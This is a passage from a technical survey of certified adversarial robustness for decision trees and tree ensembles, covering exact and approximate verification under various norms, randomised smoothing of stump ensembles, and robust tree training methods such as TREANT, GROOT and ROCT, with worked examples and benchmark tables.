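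The comparison alone is weak evidence. Gowal and colleagues' network beat the trees on both datasets where they were compared, and MNIST suits trees because most of its pixels are nearly black or white. The CIFAR-10 result is more informative, because thresholds on single pixels are a poor way to recognise animals and vehicles, yet three of the four certified networks had a higher ordinary test error than the trees.

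Later work supports the claim at small radii. *Certified Training (2022)* introduced SABR, which applies IBP only to a small box around an adversarial example instead of the attacker's whole box. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, a network trained with SABR had about 37% more active units than one trained with IBP, a sign of weaker regularisation. In Mao and colleagues' experiments at small radii, less regularised networks had higher certified accuracy. Certified accuracy at 2/255 has risen from 56.0% with well-tuned IBP to 65.1% with AD-CERT, and ordinary accuracy from 67.5% to 79.2%.

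The evidence is much weaker at 8/255, the radius in the 2019 comparison. Mao and colleagues found no clear relationship between regularisation and certified accuracy at large radii, and warned that reducing regularisation in the wrong way can be harmful. Since 2019, better training of plain IBP has lowered the certified error on CIFAR-10 by 3.2 points, and the newer combined losses have lowered it by only another 0.6 points. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

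The networks still lose a lot of accuracy on unmodified images. At 8/255, AD-CERT classifies 53.7% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the same architecture reaches 91.3% with ordinary training. This loss may be unavoidable when certifying this type of network, so it doesn't prove that the regularisation was unnecessary.

Andriushchenko and Hein also asked whether bounds for networks could be both tight and easy to compute. But according to *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023), the loose IBP bounds consistently train better networks than tighter ones do. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the smoother and more continuous loss that loose bounds produce, which is easier to minimise. Boosted trees avoid this difficulty because each split is a convex problem in two leaf values.

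Andriushchenko and Hein advised against adversarial training for trees because the tree-wise bound is already tight and quick to compute. For standard networks, neither a bound nor adversarial examples are enough alone, and the best training methods now combine them. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, an adversarially trained network in Mao and colleagues' benchmark withstood attacks on 93.8% of the test images, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each.

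## From mid-2019: tighter certificates and other distance measures

The tree-wise bound can be very loose for ordinary ensembles. In June 2019, Chen and colleagues published a verification method that starts from this bound and tightens it in steps until it is exact. Later researchers studied perturbations limited in the l₁ or l₂ norm, for which the fast exact check for stumps does not work.

### Jointly reachable leaves as cliques

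Chen and colleagues compare boxes two at a time to find the worst combination of leaves that a single allowed input can reach. Comparing pairs is enough because if every two boxes in a collection overlap, all of them share a point.

This holds because each box covers an interval on each feature. On any one feature, the interval that starts last overlaps the one that ends first, so the last start comes before the first end. Every value between these two lies in all the intervals, and choosing such a value for each feature gives a point inside all the boxes. Discs don't have this property, since three of them can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point.

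The method builds a graph with one vertex for each leaf that the attacker can reach and an edge between any two leaves whose boxes overlap. A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair shares an edge. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so in an ensemble of T trees, a clique of T leaves contains one leaf from each tree. These cliques are exactly the leaf combinations that some allowed input produces, so the worst-case margin is the smallest sum of leaf values among them.

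This also shows that exact verification is easy when there are few features. With T trees of n leaves each and d features, the number of cliques is at most of the order of (2Tn)^d. For 100 trees of 16 leaves and two features, this bound is about 10 million, compared with 10¹²⁰ ways to pick one leaf from each tree. But with eight features, as in cod-rna, the bound is already about 10²⁸.

### Merging trees in groups

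For larger problems, Chen and colleagues divide the trees into small groups and list the cliques within each group. They start with the overlapping pairs of leaves from the first two trees, and replace each pair with the box that the two leaves share and the sum of their values. They then combine these boxes with the leaves of the third tree in the same way, and continue until the whole group can be treated as one larger tree.

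Adding up the groups' worst values gives a sound bound that is at least as good as the tree-wise bound. Merging the groups again tightens the bound, and when only one group is left, the bound is exact. The user can stop after any level of merging.

This example adds two stumps on x₂ to the depth-2 tree and the stump from the first section, with x = (0.45, 0.70) and ε = 0.1. The first new stump returns −0.5 below 0.64 and +0.3 otherwise. The second returns +0.2 below 0.75 and −0.1 otherwise. Without an attack, the margin is 2.0.

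| Groups | Worst value of each group | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Four single trees | −0.4, −0.3, −0.5, −0.1 | −1.3 |
| Two pairs | 0.2, −0.3 | −0.1 |
| All four trees together | 0.3 | 0.3 (exact) |

The bound for two pairs still combines a leaf that requires x₂ ≥ 0.65 with one that requires x₂ < 0.64. The last merge removes this combination and certifies the point.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on XGBoost models trained on nine datasets, either normally or with their robust split score. For each test point, they searched for the largest radius the method could certify and compared it with the exact distance computed by the integer program. In each cell below, the first figure is for the ordinary model and the second for the robust one.

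| Dataset | Certified radius as a share of the exact distance | Integer program, time per point | Clique method, time per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 86% / 97% | 0.06 s / 0.03 s | 0.02 s / 0.01 s |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 81% / 98% | 23 s / 92 s | 0.6 s / 3.7 s |
| MNIST, ten digits | 100% / 96% | 6 min / 10 min | 5 s / 13 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86% / 78% | 19 min / 41 min | 12 s / 18 s |
| Webspam (spam web pages) | 66% / 73% | 47 s / 84 s | 0.4 s / 0.3 s |
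| HIGGS | 79% / 75% | 68 min / 59 min | 1.3 s / 1.4 s |

The shares for the slowest models are less reliable, because Chen and colleagues ran the integer program on only 50 points for those models instead of 500. They also tried a simpler approximation that lets the program's 0-or-1 variables take fractional values. On the robust ten-digit model, it certified an average radius of 0.019, compared with 0.253 for the clique method, and took about forty times as long.

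The method works for any box, so the attacker's limit can differ between features. Chen and colleagues used this to find MNIST pixels that can take any value without changing the prediction for a given image, as long as the other pixels stay the same.

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) searches the same graph of overlapping leaves, but its search gives both a lower and an upper bound whenever the user stops it.

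Exact verification remains slow. In their 2025 comparison, Gerlach and colleagues found that the time to solve the integer program still grew exponentially with model size. Random forests took about ten times as long to verify as boosted trees, though differences in tree depth and number of trees may account for some of this.

### When features share a budget

Against an l∞ attacker, a boosted stump ensemble splits into one small problem per feature. An l₁ attacker has a single budget for all features and must decide where to spend it. Suppose an ensemble has a margin of 1.0 at some point and three stumps, each on a different feature:

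| Stump | Distance to its threshold | Loss of margin if the attacker crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

An l∞ attacker with ε = 0.5 can cross all three thresholds and lower the margin to −0.6. An l₁ attacker with a budget of 0.7 can cross either the first two, which leaves a margin of 0.1, or the third alone, which leaves 0.3, so the point is robust to this attack. Crossing the third threshold lowers the margin most per unit of distance, but leaves too little budget to cross either of the others. A verifier that always chose the threshold with the best ratio first would therefore underestimate the possible damage and be unsound.

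Wang and colleagues base their NP-completeness proof for stump ensembles, which covers every finite p above 0, on the knapsack problem. That problem asks whether some selection of items has a total weight of at most C and a total value of at least D. Each item becomes a stump on its own feature. Crossing the stump's threshold lowers the margin by the item's value. The distance to the threshold is the item's weight raised to the power 1/p, because under the l_p norm the p-th powers of the changes add up. With a starting margin of D and a radius of C^(1/p), the attacker can bring the margin down to zero or below exactly when such a selection exists.

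The l₀ norm is an exception because it counts how many features change, regardless of how far each one moves. An attacker who may change k features therefore picks the k that reduce the margin most. The exact check only has to find the largest possible reduction in the margin for each feature and sort the results.

*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) shows that restricting the structure of the trees makes l_p verification fast for ensembles that predict by voting. But *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) proves that l_p verification remains NP-hard for boosted ensembles with the same restriction.

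### A sound bound by dynamic programming

Knapsack problems become manageable when the weights are multiples of a fixed step, and Wang and colleagues use this to compute a bound. They divide the attacker's budget into small steps and fill in a table, one feature at a time. For the l₁ norm, the entry D(a, j) is a lower bound on what the first j features can contribute to the margin when the attacker has a steps to spend:

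D(a, j + 1) = min { D(a − b + 1, j) + C(b, j + 1) : b = 1, …, a }

Here C(b, j + 1) is the lowest contribution that feature j + 1 can make within b steps. The "+ 1" in the first term gives the attacker an extra step, so rounding never understates their budget and the bound is sound.

In the three-stump example, steps of 0.1 give the exact worst-case margin of 0.1. With steps of 0.2, rounding lets the attacker cross both the first and third thresholds, and the bound falls to −0.1. Smaller steps tighten the bound but require a larger table.

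Wang and colleagues trained ensembles of 20 stumps with Andriushchenko and Hein's l∞ method and tested the bound on them. On five datasets, the robust error computed from the bound was at most 0.1 percentage points above the exact l₁ error, and the calculation was 40 to 120 times as fast as the integer program.

Their exact l₀ check showed a serious weakness in the same models. On breast cancer, robust error was 10.9% when the attacker could change every feature by up to 0.3, but 95.6% when the attacker could change one feature by any amount. On diabetes, the l₀ error was 100%. The image models, which combine evidence from more features, did better, with l₀ errors of 4.5% on MNIST 1 vs. 5 and 26.4% on MNIST 2 vs. 6.

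### Trees and training for l_p norms

The clique method needs one more step for l_p norms because the attacker's region is no longer a box. In the depth-2 tree, the input (0.45, 0.70) is 0.05 away from the region x₁ ≥ 0.5 and just over 0.05 away from x₂ < 0.65. An l₁ attacker with a radius of 0.08 can reach either region but not their overlap, which is just over 0.10 away. Wang and colleagues therefore measure the distance from the input to the box that each clique shares, and discard the clique if that distance exceeds the radius. On ensembles of 20 trees, two levels of merging matched the exact l₁ error on four of five datasets and came within 0.2 percentage points on the fifth.

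They also used their bounds for training. For stumps, each update minimises the exponential loss computed from the dynamic-programming bound. This loss is still convex in the two leaf values. The radius starts small and grows with the ensemble, because training the first stumps at the full radius made it harder for later ones to use interactions between features.

The table compares stump ensembles under an l₁ attack. Each cell gives the ordinary test error followed by the exact robust test error, in per cent.

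| Dataset | l₁ radius | Ordinary training | Trained for l∞ | Trained for l₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.0 | 0.7 / 95.6 | 4.4 / 99.3 | 1.5 / 35.8 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 21.4 / 37.7 | 29.2 / 35.1 | 27.3 / 31.8 |
| Sandals vs. sneakers | 0.5 | 5.1 / 87.5 | 9.3 / 57.1 | 12.4 / 32.2 |
| MNIST 1 vs. 5 | 1.0 | 0.6 / 66.0 | 1.3 / 17.5 | 4.5 / 16.2 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 1.0 | 2.8 / 99.5 | 3.9 / 44.2 | 7.7 / 33.5 |

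An l₁ radius of 1.0 lets the attacker move one feature across its whole range, which explains why l∞ training was useless on the breast cancer dataset. Training for l₁ helped much less on MNIST 1 vs. 5, where it lowered the robust error by 1.2 points and raised the ordinary error by 3.2.

In a tree, the attacker uses up budget on the way to a leaf. Under the l₂ norm, an attacker with a radius of 0.5 who changes one feature by 0.3 to cross the first threshold has 0.4 left for other features, since 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5². The training algorithm tracks the remaining budget within each tree, but across trees it uses the tree-wise bound, as if the attacker had a new budget for every tree.

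Training for l₁ lowered the trees' robust error on all four datasets tested, but trees still did worse than stumps when both were tested at the same radius. The trees' robust error was 47.1% on breast cancer and 65.2% on sandals vs. sneakers. The comparison doesn't prove that trees are inherently worse, because these ensembles had only five trees and Wang and colleagues trained each image model on 5,000 images. For l∞, by contrast, trees usually did better than stumps.

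### Smoothing a stump ensemble

Horváth and colleagues avoid the knapsack problem by certifying a different classifier. They adapt randomised smoothing, a method from neural network research. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to the input and returns the class that the original model, called the base model, is most likely to predict. Moving the input slightly also shifts the distribution of noisy inputs only slightly, so a class with a high probability stays ahead. If the correct class has probability p > ½, the prediction cannot change within a radius R:

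- l₂ norm, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ: R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function
- l₁ norm, uniform noise between −λ and λ: R = 2λ(p − ½)

For most models, p is too hard to calculate, so researchers estimate it from samples, often 100,000 per input. The resulting certificate holds only with high probability, typically 99.9%. Sampling also limits the certified l₂ radius, which is at most about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 samples agree.

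For stumps, Horváth and colleagues can calculate p exactly. They start from the meta-stumps, one step function for each feature. The probability of each step is the probability that the noisy feature falls in its interval. Because the noise is independent across features, the algorithm can add the features' contributions one at a time, updating the distribution of the total. It first rounds every leaf value to a grid, usually of 100 steps, so that the number of possible totals doesn't grow exponentially. The smoothed model itself uses the rounded values, so the calculation is still exact.

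Take the three-stump ensemble from the section on exact training, with x = (0.5, 0.4), and add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2:

| Noisy feature | Contribution to the margin | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ below 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.309 |
| x₁ from 0.4 up to 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.383 |
| x₁ at 0.6 or above | 0.3 | 0.309 |
| x₂ below 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.067 |
| x₂ at 0.1 or above | 0.5 | 0.933 |

The total is negative only when x₁ is below 0.4 and x₂ is below 0.1, which has a probability of 0.309 × 0.067 = 0.021. The correct class therefore has a probability of 0.979, and the smoothed classifier is robust up to an l₂ radius of 0.41. The base model misclassifies inputs just below the point (0.4, 0.1), at a distance of about 0.32. Both results are correct because they describe different classifiers, and the guarantee doesn't cover the base model when it is deployed without smoothing.

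Training has to take the noise into account. Horváth and colleagues choose each threshold and its leaf values using the probability that each noisy training point falls on either side. On the breast cancer dataset with σ = 1, an ensemble trained without noise and then smoothed classified 26.3% of test points correctly, compared with 100% for their method. They also developed boosting methods that give more weight to points without a certificate at the chosen radius.

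The next table compares the certified accuracy of their boosted models with that of Wang and colleagues' stumps, in per cent.

| Dataset | l₁ radius | Wang and colleagues | Smoothed | l₂ radius | Wang and colleagues | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.0 | 64.2 | 83.9 | 0.7 | 60.6 | 82.5 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 68.2 | 72.1 | 0.05 | – | 71.4 |
| Sandals vs. sneakers | 0.5 | 67.8 | 84.2 | 0.4 | 51.5 | 84.5 |
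| MNIST 1 vs. 5 | 1.0 | 83.8 | 98.1 | 0.8 | 63.4 | 96.3 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 1.0 | 66.5 | 94.1 | 0.8 | 23.0 | 89.6 |

The earlier l₁ figures come from the exact solver, so the gap means the smoothed models are more robust and isn't due to a loose bound. Smoothing may not account for the whole gap, however, because Wang and colleagues used only 20 or 40 stumps, while one of the smoothed MNIST models had more than 500. Certifying the whole test set took less than a minute on every dataset.

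With more noise, some of the trained thresholds lay outside the range of the original data, where only noisy inputs could cross them. One such model certified 87.3% of the MNIST 1 vs. 5 test images at an l₁ radius of 4.0.

The method also handles categorical features such as occupation, whose values have no natural distance between them. It adds no noise to these features. Instead, it finds the most harmful change to each one and sums the largest effects, up to the number of changes the attacker is allowed. On the Adult dataset, which uses census records to predict income, accuracy averaged over the two classes was 77.5% without an attack. The certified figure was 61.7% when the attacker could change one categorical feature and move the numerical features by an l₂ distance of 0.25.

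Smoothing with exact probabilities extends to single trees but not to general ensembles. Two trees that test the same feature are affected by the same noise, so their outputs are not independent. Grouping by feature no longer solves this when each path tests several features.

### A distance measured inside the trees

A certificate can also use a distance defined by the trees themselves. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (Mahler, 2026) gives every internal node of a trained forest a weight, for example based on how much its split reduces uncertainty. The distance between two inputs in one tree is the total weight of the nodes on the path between their leaves. The overall distance δ is the sum of these distances over all trees divided by the forest's total node weight, so it lies between 0 and 1.

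Mahler then fits a new linear model to features that record which nodes an input passes through. With suitable scaling, the squared Euclidean distance between two inputs' feature vectors equals δ, so the model's scores for them differ by at most ‖w‖√δ, where ‖w‖ is the length of the model's weight vector. An input with margin m therefore gets the same prediction as every input for which δ < (m/‖w‖)².

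This distance can differ greatly from the size of the change to the input. In the depth-2 tree from the first section, moving from (0.45, 0.70) to (0.50, 0.70) changes one feature by 0.05. But the two inputs take different branches at the root, and the path between their leaves passes through all three internal nodes, so δ is 1, the largest possible value. Moving from (0.45, 0.70) to (0, 1) changes the features by 0.45 and 0.30, but both inputs reach leaf B, so δ is 0. A certificate for small δ can therefore cover some large changes to the input and exclude some small ones.

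On a breast cancer dataset, Mahler's model correctly classified 97.2% of test points, and the certified share fell to half of that at δ = 0.0017. On a spam email dataset, accuracy was 95.4% and the corresponding distance was about 0.00003. There is no fixed conversion from these values to an l∞ or l₂ radius. Mahler states that the certificate applies to the new linear model, not the original forest, and does not cover arbitrary changes to the raw input.

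A certificate for raw inputs would still be possible. The linear model adds a fixed amount for each node an input passes through, so each tree's contribution depends only on the leaf the input reaches. The model is therefore another sum of trees, which the clique method or the integer program could check directly against l∞ changes.

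## 2019 to 2021: single readable trees trained against an attacker

A single tree is easy to certify exactly, because one pass over its leaves is enough in any l_p norm. A person can also read a small tree. A tree of depth 4 applies at most four tests to an input and has at most 16 leaves, so it fits on one page. Vos (2025), in *Decision Tree Learning*, argues that people have difficulty trusting a model when they can't understand how it makes its predictions, and that ensembles are too complex to understand.

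A readable tree can still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers published three methods that train individual trees against an attacker. TREANT and GROOT grow the tree greedily, one split at a time, while ROCT searches for the best possible tree of a given depth.

### Attackers described by rules and a budget

Many real attackers don't behave like the l∞ attacker. A loan applicant might overstate their income but would not understate it, and can't alter the bank's own records. *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes the attacker by a list of rules and a budget. Each rule specifies a feature, the values of that feature it applies to, how much the attacker can add or subtract, and how much of the budget this uses. The attacker can apply the rules in any order, and repeat them, until the budget runs out.

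These are their rules for a census dataset used to predict income:

| Change | Condition | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to work without pay | has never worked | 1 |
| Claim never to have married | divorced or separated | 1 |
| Give "other service" as occupation | none | 1 |
| Lower the education level by one | none | 20 |
| Add up to $2,000 of capital gains | none | 50 |
| Add up to 4 working hours per week | none | 100 |

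With a budget of 30, the attacker can make the three changes that use the least budget and also lower education by one step. A budget of 120 lets them lower education by six steps, or add four hours and lower education by one step.

An l∞ ball can't express most of this threat model. The ball is symmetric, but this attacker can lower their education level and not raise it. Features without a rule stay fixed, and categories such as marital status have no natural distance between them. The attacker must also choose which changes to make within the budget, whereas an l∞ attacker can change every feature by up to ε at once.

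The description is only as realistic as the rules. Calzavara and colleagues selected the features after studying their importance and distribution in the data, but they assumed the costs. In a wine dataset, for example, they let the attacker raise an alcohol content below 11% by 0.5 percentage points at a cost of 20.

### Minimising the loss under attack

Like the method of Chen and colleagues, TREANT first identifies the training points that the attacker can move to either side of a candidate split. For each of these points, it counts the larger of the losses in the two leaves. If the loss function is convex, the total loss is convex in the two leaf values, as with Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted stumps, so a numerical solver can find the pair of values that minimises it.

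Calzavara and colleagues illustrate the method with seven training points whose target values are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The loss is the sum of squared errors. A split on feature p sends the first three points left and the other four right. The attacker can change p by up to 1, so it can move only the third point, with target 0, across the threshold.

| Tree | Leaf values | Loss under attack |
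|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stump | −1 and 2 | 5 |
| Robust stump | −1.5 and 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Robust stump after an ordinary split of its right leaf | −1.5, 1 and 2 | 3.75 |
| The same tree with a constraint on the new leaves | −1.5, 1.5 and 2 | 3 |

The ordinary stump has a loss of 2 without an attack. When the attacker pushes the third point to the right, that point's squared error rises from 1 to 4 and the total loss rises to 5. The robust stump is fitted as if this move had already happened. Its right leaf drops to 1.6, the average of the third point's target of 0 and the four targets of 2, and its left leaf is −1.5, the average target of the two points that remain there.

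### Attack invariance

The third row of the table shows the danger of growing a tree greedily. After the root split, TREANT places the third point in the right branch, because the attacker prefers to send it there. The algorithm then splits that branch on a second feature, which the attacker can't change. The third point shares one of the new leaves with a point whose target is 2, so the best value for that leaf seems to be 1, the average of their targets.

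This reduces the third point's squared error in the right branch from 2.56 to 1. But in the left branch the error is 2.25, so the attacker now leaves the point where it was. The right branch's leaf values are optimised for an attack that no longer takes place, and the total loss rises from 3.7 to 3.75.

TREANT prevents this by requiring the attack assumed at each split to remain at least as harmful as the alternative, a property Calzavara and colleagues call attack invariance. In the example, the algorithm passes down a constraint that the third point's loss in the right branch must be at least 2.25, so the new leaf's value must be at least 1.5 instead of 1. The attacker then gains nothing by switching to the left branch, and the total loss falls to 3.

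The right leaf is not allowed to fit this training point too well, because the attacker can always choose the left branch and cause a loss of 2.25. Reducing the point's loss on the right below 2.25 would not lower its worst-case loss, and it would increase the loss of the other point in the leaf.

Andriushchenko and Hein dealt with the same problem by pruning harmful splits afterwards. TREANT's constraints prevent such splits from the start, but also rule out some trees that might have been better.

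When the attacker has a budget, the algorithm also has to record how much of it the attacker has used to bring each point to a node. It stores only this amount and not the size of the change, which is safe as long as no path tests the same attackable feature twice. TREANT therefore forbids repeated tests of an attackable feature on a path, so a tree cannot use two thresholds to pick out a middle range of that feature.

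### How TREANT performed

Calzavara and colleagues tested TREANT in random forests of up to 100 trees, so their results do not describe single readable trees. They measured the exact effect of each attack by enumeration. A forest's thresholds divide each feature into intervals, and moving a feature within an interval does not change the prediction, so trying one value per interval is enough.

The table shows accuracy under the strongest attacker, followed by the ROC AUC, which is the probability that the model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. An ROC AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. All three methods were trained against the same budget that the attacker used in the test.

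| Dataset and budget | Share of larger class | Adversarial boosting | Chen and colleagues | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, 120 | 75% | 78.8% / 0.793 | 74.4% / 0.528 | 84.2% / 0.887 |
| Wine, 120 | 63% | 67.7% / 0.732 | 56.8% / 0.544 | 72.8% / 0.801 |
| Credit card default, 60 | 78% | 77.7% / 0.622 | 75.9% / 0.613 | 80.9% / 0.744 |

Only TREANT was more accurate on all three datasets than always predicting the larger class. Its advantage disappeared against the weakest attackers. On the census data with a budget of 30, for instance, adversarial boosting had the same accuracy and a slightly higher AUC. TREANT also did well when the training budget was much smaller than the attacker's, which is useful because the real budget is usually unknown.

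The robust split score of Chen and colleagues did worse here than adversarial boosting, but Andriushchenko and Hein found that it did better against l∞ attacks on six of eight datasets. The type of attacker may partly explain the difference, since Chen and colleagues designed their score for symmetric changes. Calzavara and colleagues attribute the score's worse results to its four-case heuristic and lack of attack invariance.

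TREANT's main disadvantage is that training is slow, taking hours according to Vos. It calls a numerical solver for every candidate split, and the number of possible attacks grows quickly with the number of rules. Vos and Verwer estimate that the running time grows with the square of the number of training points and exponentially with the number of rules.

### GROOT: separate limits for each feature

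Vos and Verwer wanted to keep much of this flexibility with less computation. In their 2020 method, GROOT, the user gives each feature a pair of numbers for how far the attacker can lower and raise it. The pair (0, 0) fixes a feature, (0, ∞) allows only increases, and (ε, ε) for every feature gives the usual l∞ attacker.

There are no costs or conditions, so the attacker can change every feature up to its limit at the same time. The reachable inputs again form a box, although it may extend further on one side of the point than on the other. GROOT therefore can't represent an attacker who must choose between changing their education level and changing their working hours.

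The user can also specify which classes of examples an attacker would alter. A spammer wants spam to look legitimate, but an ordinary sender has no reason to make a legitimate message look like spam. Training a model to resist changes to legitimate messages as well lowers its accuracy unnecessarily.

### Worst-case impurity without a search

GROOT scores splits by Gini impurity. For a set of points in which a share p belongs to class 1, the impurity is 1 − p² − (1 − p)². It is 0 when all points have the same class and 0.5 when the two classes are equally common. A split's score is the average impurity of its two sides, weighted by the number of points on each side. Lower scores are better, and the attacker tries to make the score as high as possible.

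Suppose only class 1 attacks. Let L₀ and L₁ be the numbers of points of each class that always go left, R₀ and R₁ the numbers that always go right, and I₁ the number of class 1 points that can go either way. The attacker chooses how many of these, x, to put on the left. The impurity is a concave function of x, and it has its maximum at:

x′ = (L₀(R₁ + I₁) − L₁R₀) / (L₀ + R₀)

At this value the class proportions balance, as in Chen and colleagues' method for information gain. If x′ is not a whole number, GROOT tries the whole numbers on either side. If x′ lies outside the range from 0 to I₁, the attacker has too few movable points to balance the classes, and the worst case is the nearer end of the range.

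For example, let L₀ = 5, L₁ = 1, R₀ = 1, R₁ = 5 and I₁ = 2. The formula gives x′ = (5 × 7 − 1 × 1) / 6 = 5.67. Only two points can move, so GROOT reduces this to 2, and both points go left:

| Position of the two movable points | Left side, class 0 / class 1 | Right side, class 0 / class 1 | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the right | 5 / 1 | 1 / 7 | 0.244 |
| One on each side | 5 / 2 | 1 / 6 | 0.327 |
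| Both on the left | 5 / 3 | 1 / 5 | 0.387 |

If both points start on the right, an ordinary learner would score this split at 0.244, while GROOT scores it at 0.387 and might choose another split.

The calculation takes the same time regardless of the number of points. Sorting the feature values is therefore the slowest step, as in ordinary training, and the total time grows as n log n for n training points.

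When the attacker can move samples from both classes, there are two numbers to choose, and the maxima form a line instead of a single point. GROOT takes the point on this line closest to the current arrangement, then rounds each number and limits it to the available range. Vos describes the resulting score as equivalent to Chen and colleagues' exact score, but the procedure in the 2020 paper can miss the worst case when it limits one of the numbers.

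In one example, a node has 20 points of each class. Five of each always go left, and the attacker can move eleven class 0 points and one class 1 point, all currently on the left. The closest point on the line of maximum impurity would put six movable points of each class on the left. Only one class 1 point is movable, so GROOT lowers the class 1 count to one but keeps the class 0 count at six, which gives an impurity of 0.468. An attacker who leaves one movable point of each class on the left reaches the maximum, 0.5.

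After choosing a split, GROOT moves randomly selected points across the threshold to match the worst case, then continues splitting the two resulting groups. It therefore chooses the lower splits using data that the attacker has already changed. Unlike TREANT, GROOT has no constraints to stop a later split from giving the attacker a better option elsewhere in the tree.

Another setting, ρ, controls what share of the movable points the attacker moves. Vos and Verwer give the example of malware, where only some authors may change their code to avoid detection. Setting ρ below 1 trades some robustness for better accuracy on unchanged inputs.

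### Fourteen datasets at depth 4

Vos and Verwer compared four ways of training a single tree of depth 4 on 14 datasets, using an l∞ attacker with ε = 0.1. Because each model was one tree, they could compute the exact adversarial accuracy. Gerlach and colleagues recommend considering verification time when choosing a training method, and this time is negligible for single trees.

The table gives the adversarial accuracy on seven of the datasets and the average over all 14, in per cent:

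| Dataset | Ordinary tree | Chen and colleagues | GROOT | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase (spam email) | 34.0 | 84.3 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| Breast cancer | 34.1 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Parkinson's disease | 17.4 | 80.0 | 82.6 | 82.1 |
| Sonar | 4.9 | 33.6 | 43.2 | 50.0 |
| Banknote authentication | 93.0 | 92.9 | 94.3 | 93.8 |
| Diabetes | 72.0 | 72.9 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| Haberman (cancer survival) | 72.2 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 70.6 |
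| Average of all 14 | 55.9 | 74.9 | 76.9 | 76.6 |

GROOT and TREANT were about equally robust. GROOT scored higher on nine datasets and TREANT on four, but most of the differences were small compared with the variation between test folds. TREANT's largest lead was on the sonar data, where it reached only 50.0%. Vos and Verwer suggest that attack invariance explains the cases where TREANT did better.

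The difference in speed was much larger, with GROOT on average about a hundred times as fast as TREANT and about as fast as the heuristic of Chen and colleagues. In the version published at a 2021 machine learning conference, Vos and Verwer also trained random forests and used the image datasets MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They report training times of seconds to minutes, compared with hours for earlier methods.

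For the comparison, Vos and Verwer had to change TREANT to imitate an l∞ attacker. They gave it one rule for raising each feature and one for lowering it, with a budget large enough for every test on a path. TREANT normally lets an attacker apply a rule repeatedly, which would have allowed a feature to move by more than ε, so they limited each feature to one change. This took one added statement, according to PyPI's *groot trees*, the download page for their code. The change made the attackers identical, but it meant the experiment did not use the costs and conditions for which Calzavara and colleagues designed TREANT.

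On some datasets the attacker had little effect. An ordinary tree was as robust as GROOT's on the Haberman data and almost as robust on the banknote and diabetes data, probably because Vos and Verwer did not rescale the features. A change of 0.1 is tiny for a blood sugar reading in the hundreds but large for a feature that ranges from 0 to 1. In their later experiments, which used that range for every feature, ordinary trees had an adversarial accuracy of only 28.6% on diabetes at ε = 0.09 and 49.1% on banknotes at ε = 0.11.

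### ROCT: optimising the whole tree at once

Greedy training can fail completely on the XOR pattern, where the label is positive when exactly one of two features is high. The training points form four clusters in the corners of a square, with opposite corners sharing a label. Any single split down the middle leaves as many positive points as negative ones on each side, so it does not improve the classification by itself. But a tree of depth 2 that makes this split and then splits each half on the other feature classifies every point correctly. On such data with ε = 0.1, both GROOT and TREANT failed to find a good tree.

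*Robust Optimal Classification Trees against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2022) avoids this problem by choosing all the splits and leaf labels together. Its method, ROCT, dates from September 2021 and minimises the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one.

For a single tree with 0-1 loss, the attacker's side of the min-max problem becomes very simple. The only thing that matters about a change is which leaf the point ends up in, and the attacker succeeds if at least one reachable leaf has the wrong label. Training therefore becomes an ordinary minimisation:

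minimise over trees:  the number of training points i that can reach a leaf with a label other than yᵢ

Training a single tree against an attacker can be written as a mixed-integer linear program. The solver chooses a feature and a threshold for each node and a label for each leaf. For each point and node, two yes-or-no variables record whether the point can go left and whether it can go right, and both can be true. If a point can reach a leaf with the wrong label, a constraint forces that point's error variable to 1. The solver minimises the sum of these error variables.

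Suppose ε = 0.2 and the data are three points, A = (0.2, 0.2) with one label, and B = (0.5, 0.8) and C = (0.8, 0.3) with the other. On the first feature, the attacker can move A anywhere from 0 to 0.4, B from 0.3 to 0.7 and C from 0.6 to 1. A split at 0.5 keeps A on the left and C on the right, but B can reach both leaves. The left leaf has A's label, so the program counts B as an error. No tree of depth 1 makes fewer than one error on these points. With depth 2, the solver can make all three points safe by first splitting the second feature at 0.55, which separates B from the other two, and then splitting the first feature at 0.5, which separates A from C.

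Vos and Verwer also express the problem as maximum satisfiability, or MaxSAT. A MaxSAT solver takes two lists of logical statements and must satisfy all of the first and as many as possible of the second. Here, the first list describes how points move through the tree, and the second has one statement per training point, that the point is not an error.

### How much the optimal tree gained

Vos and Verwer tested ROCT on eight datasets with three radii each. Every method had 30 minutes per tree, with the depth chosen by cross-validation. The best version of ROCT started from a GROOT tree and improved it with the integer program. Its average adversarial accuracy on test data was 73.5%, compared with 72.6% for GROOT, 69.2% for TREANT and 38.8% for ordinary trees. The standard errors were about 1.5 percentage points, so the lead over GROOT is small. TREANT often ran out of time, and Vos and Verwer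 then replaced its tree with a constant prediction.

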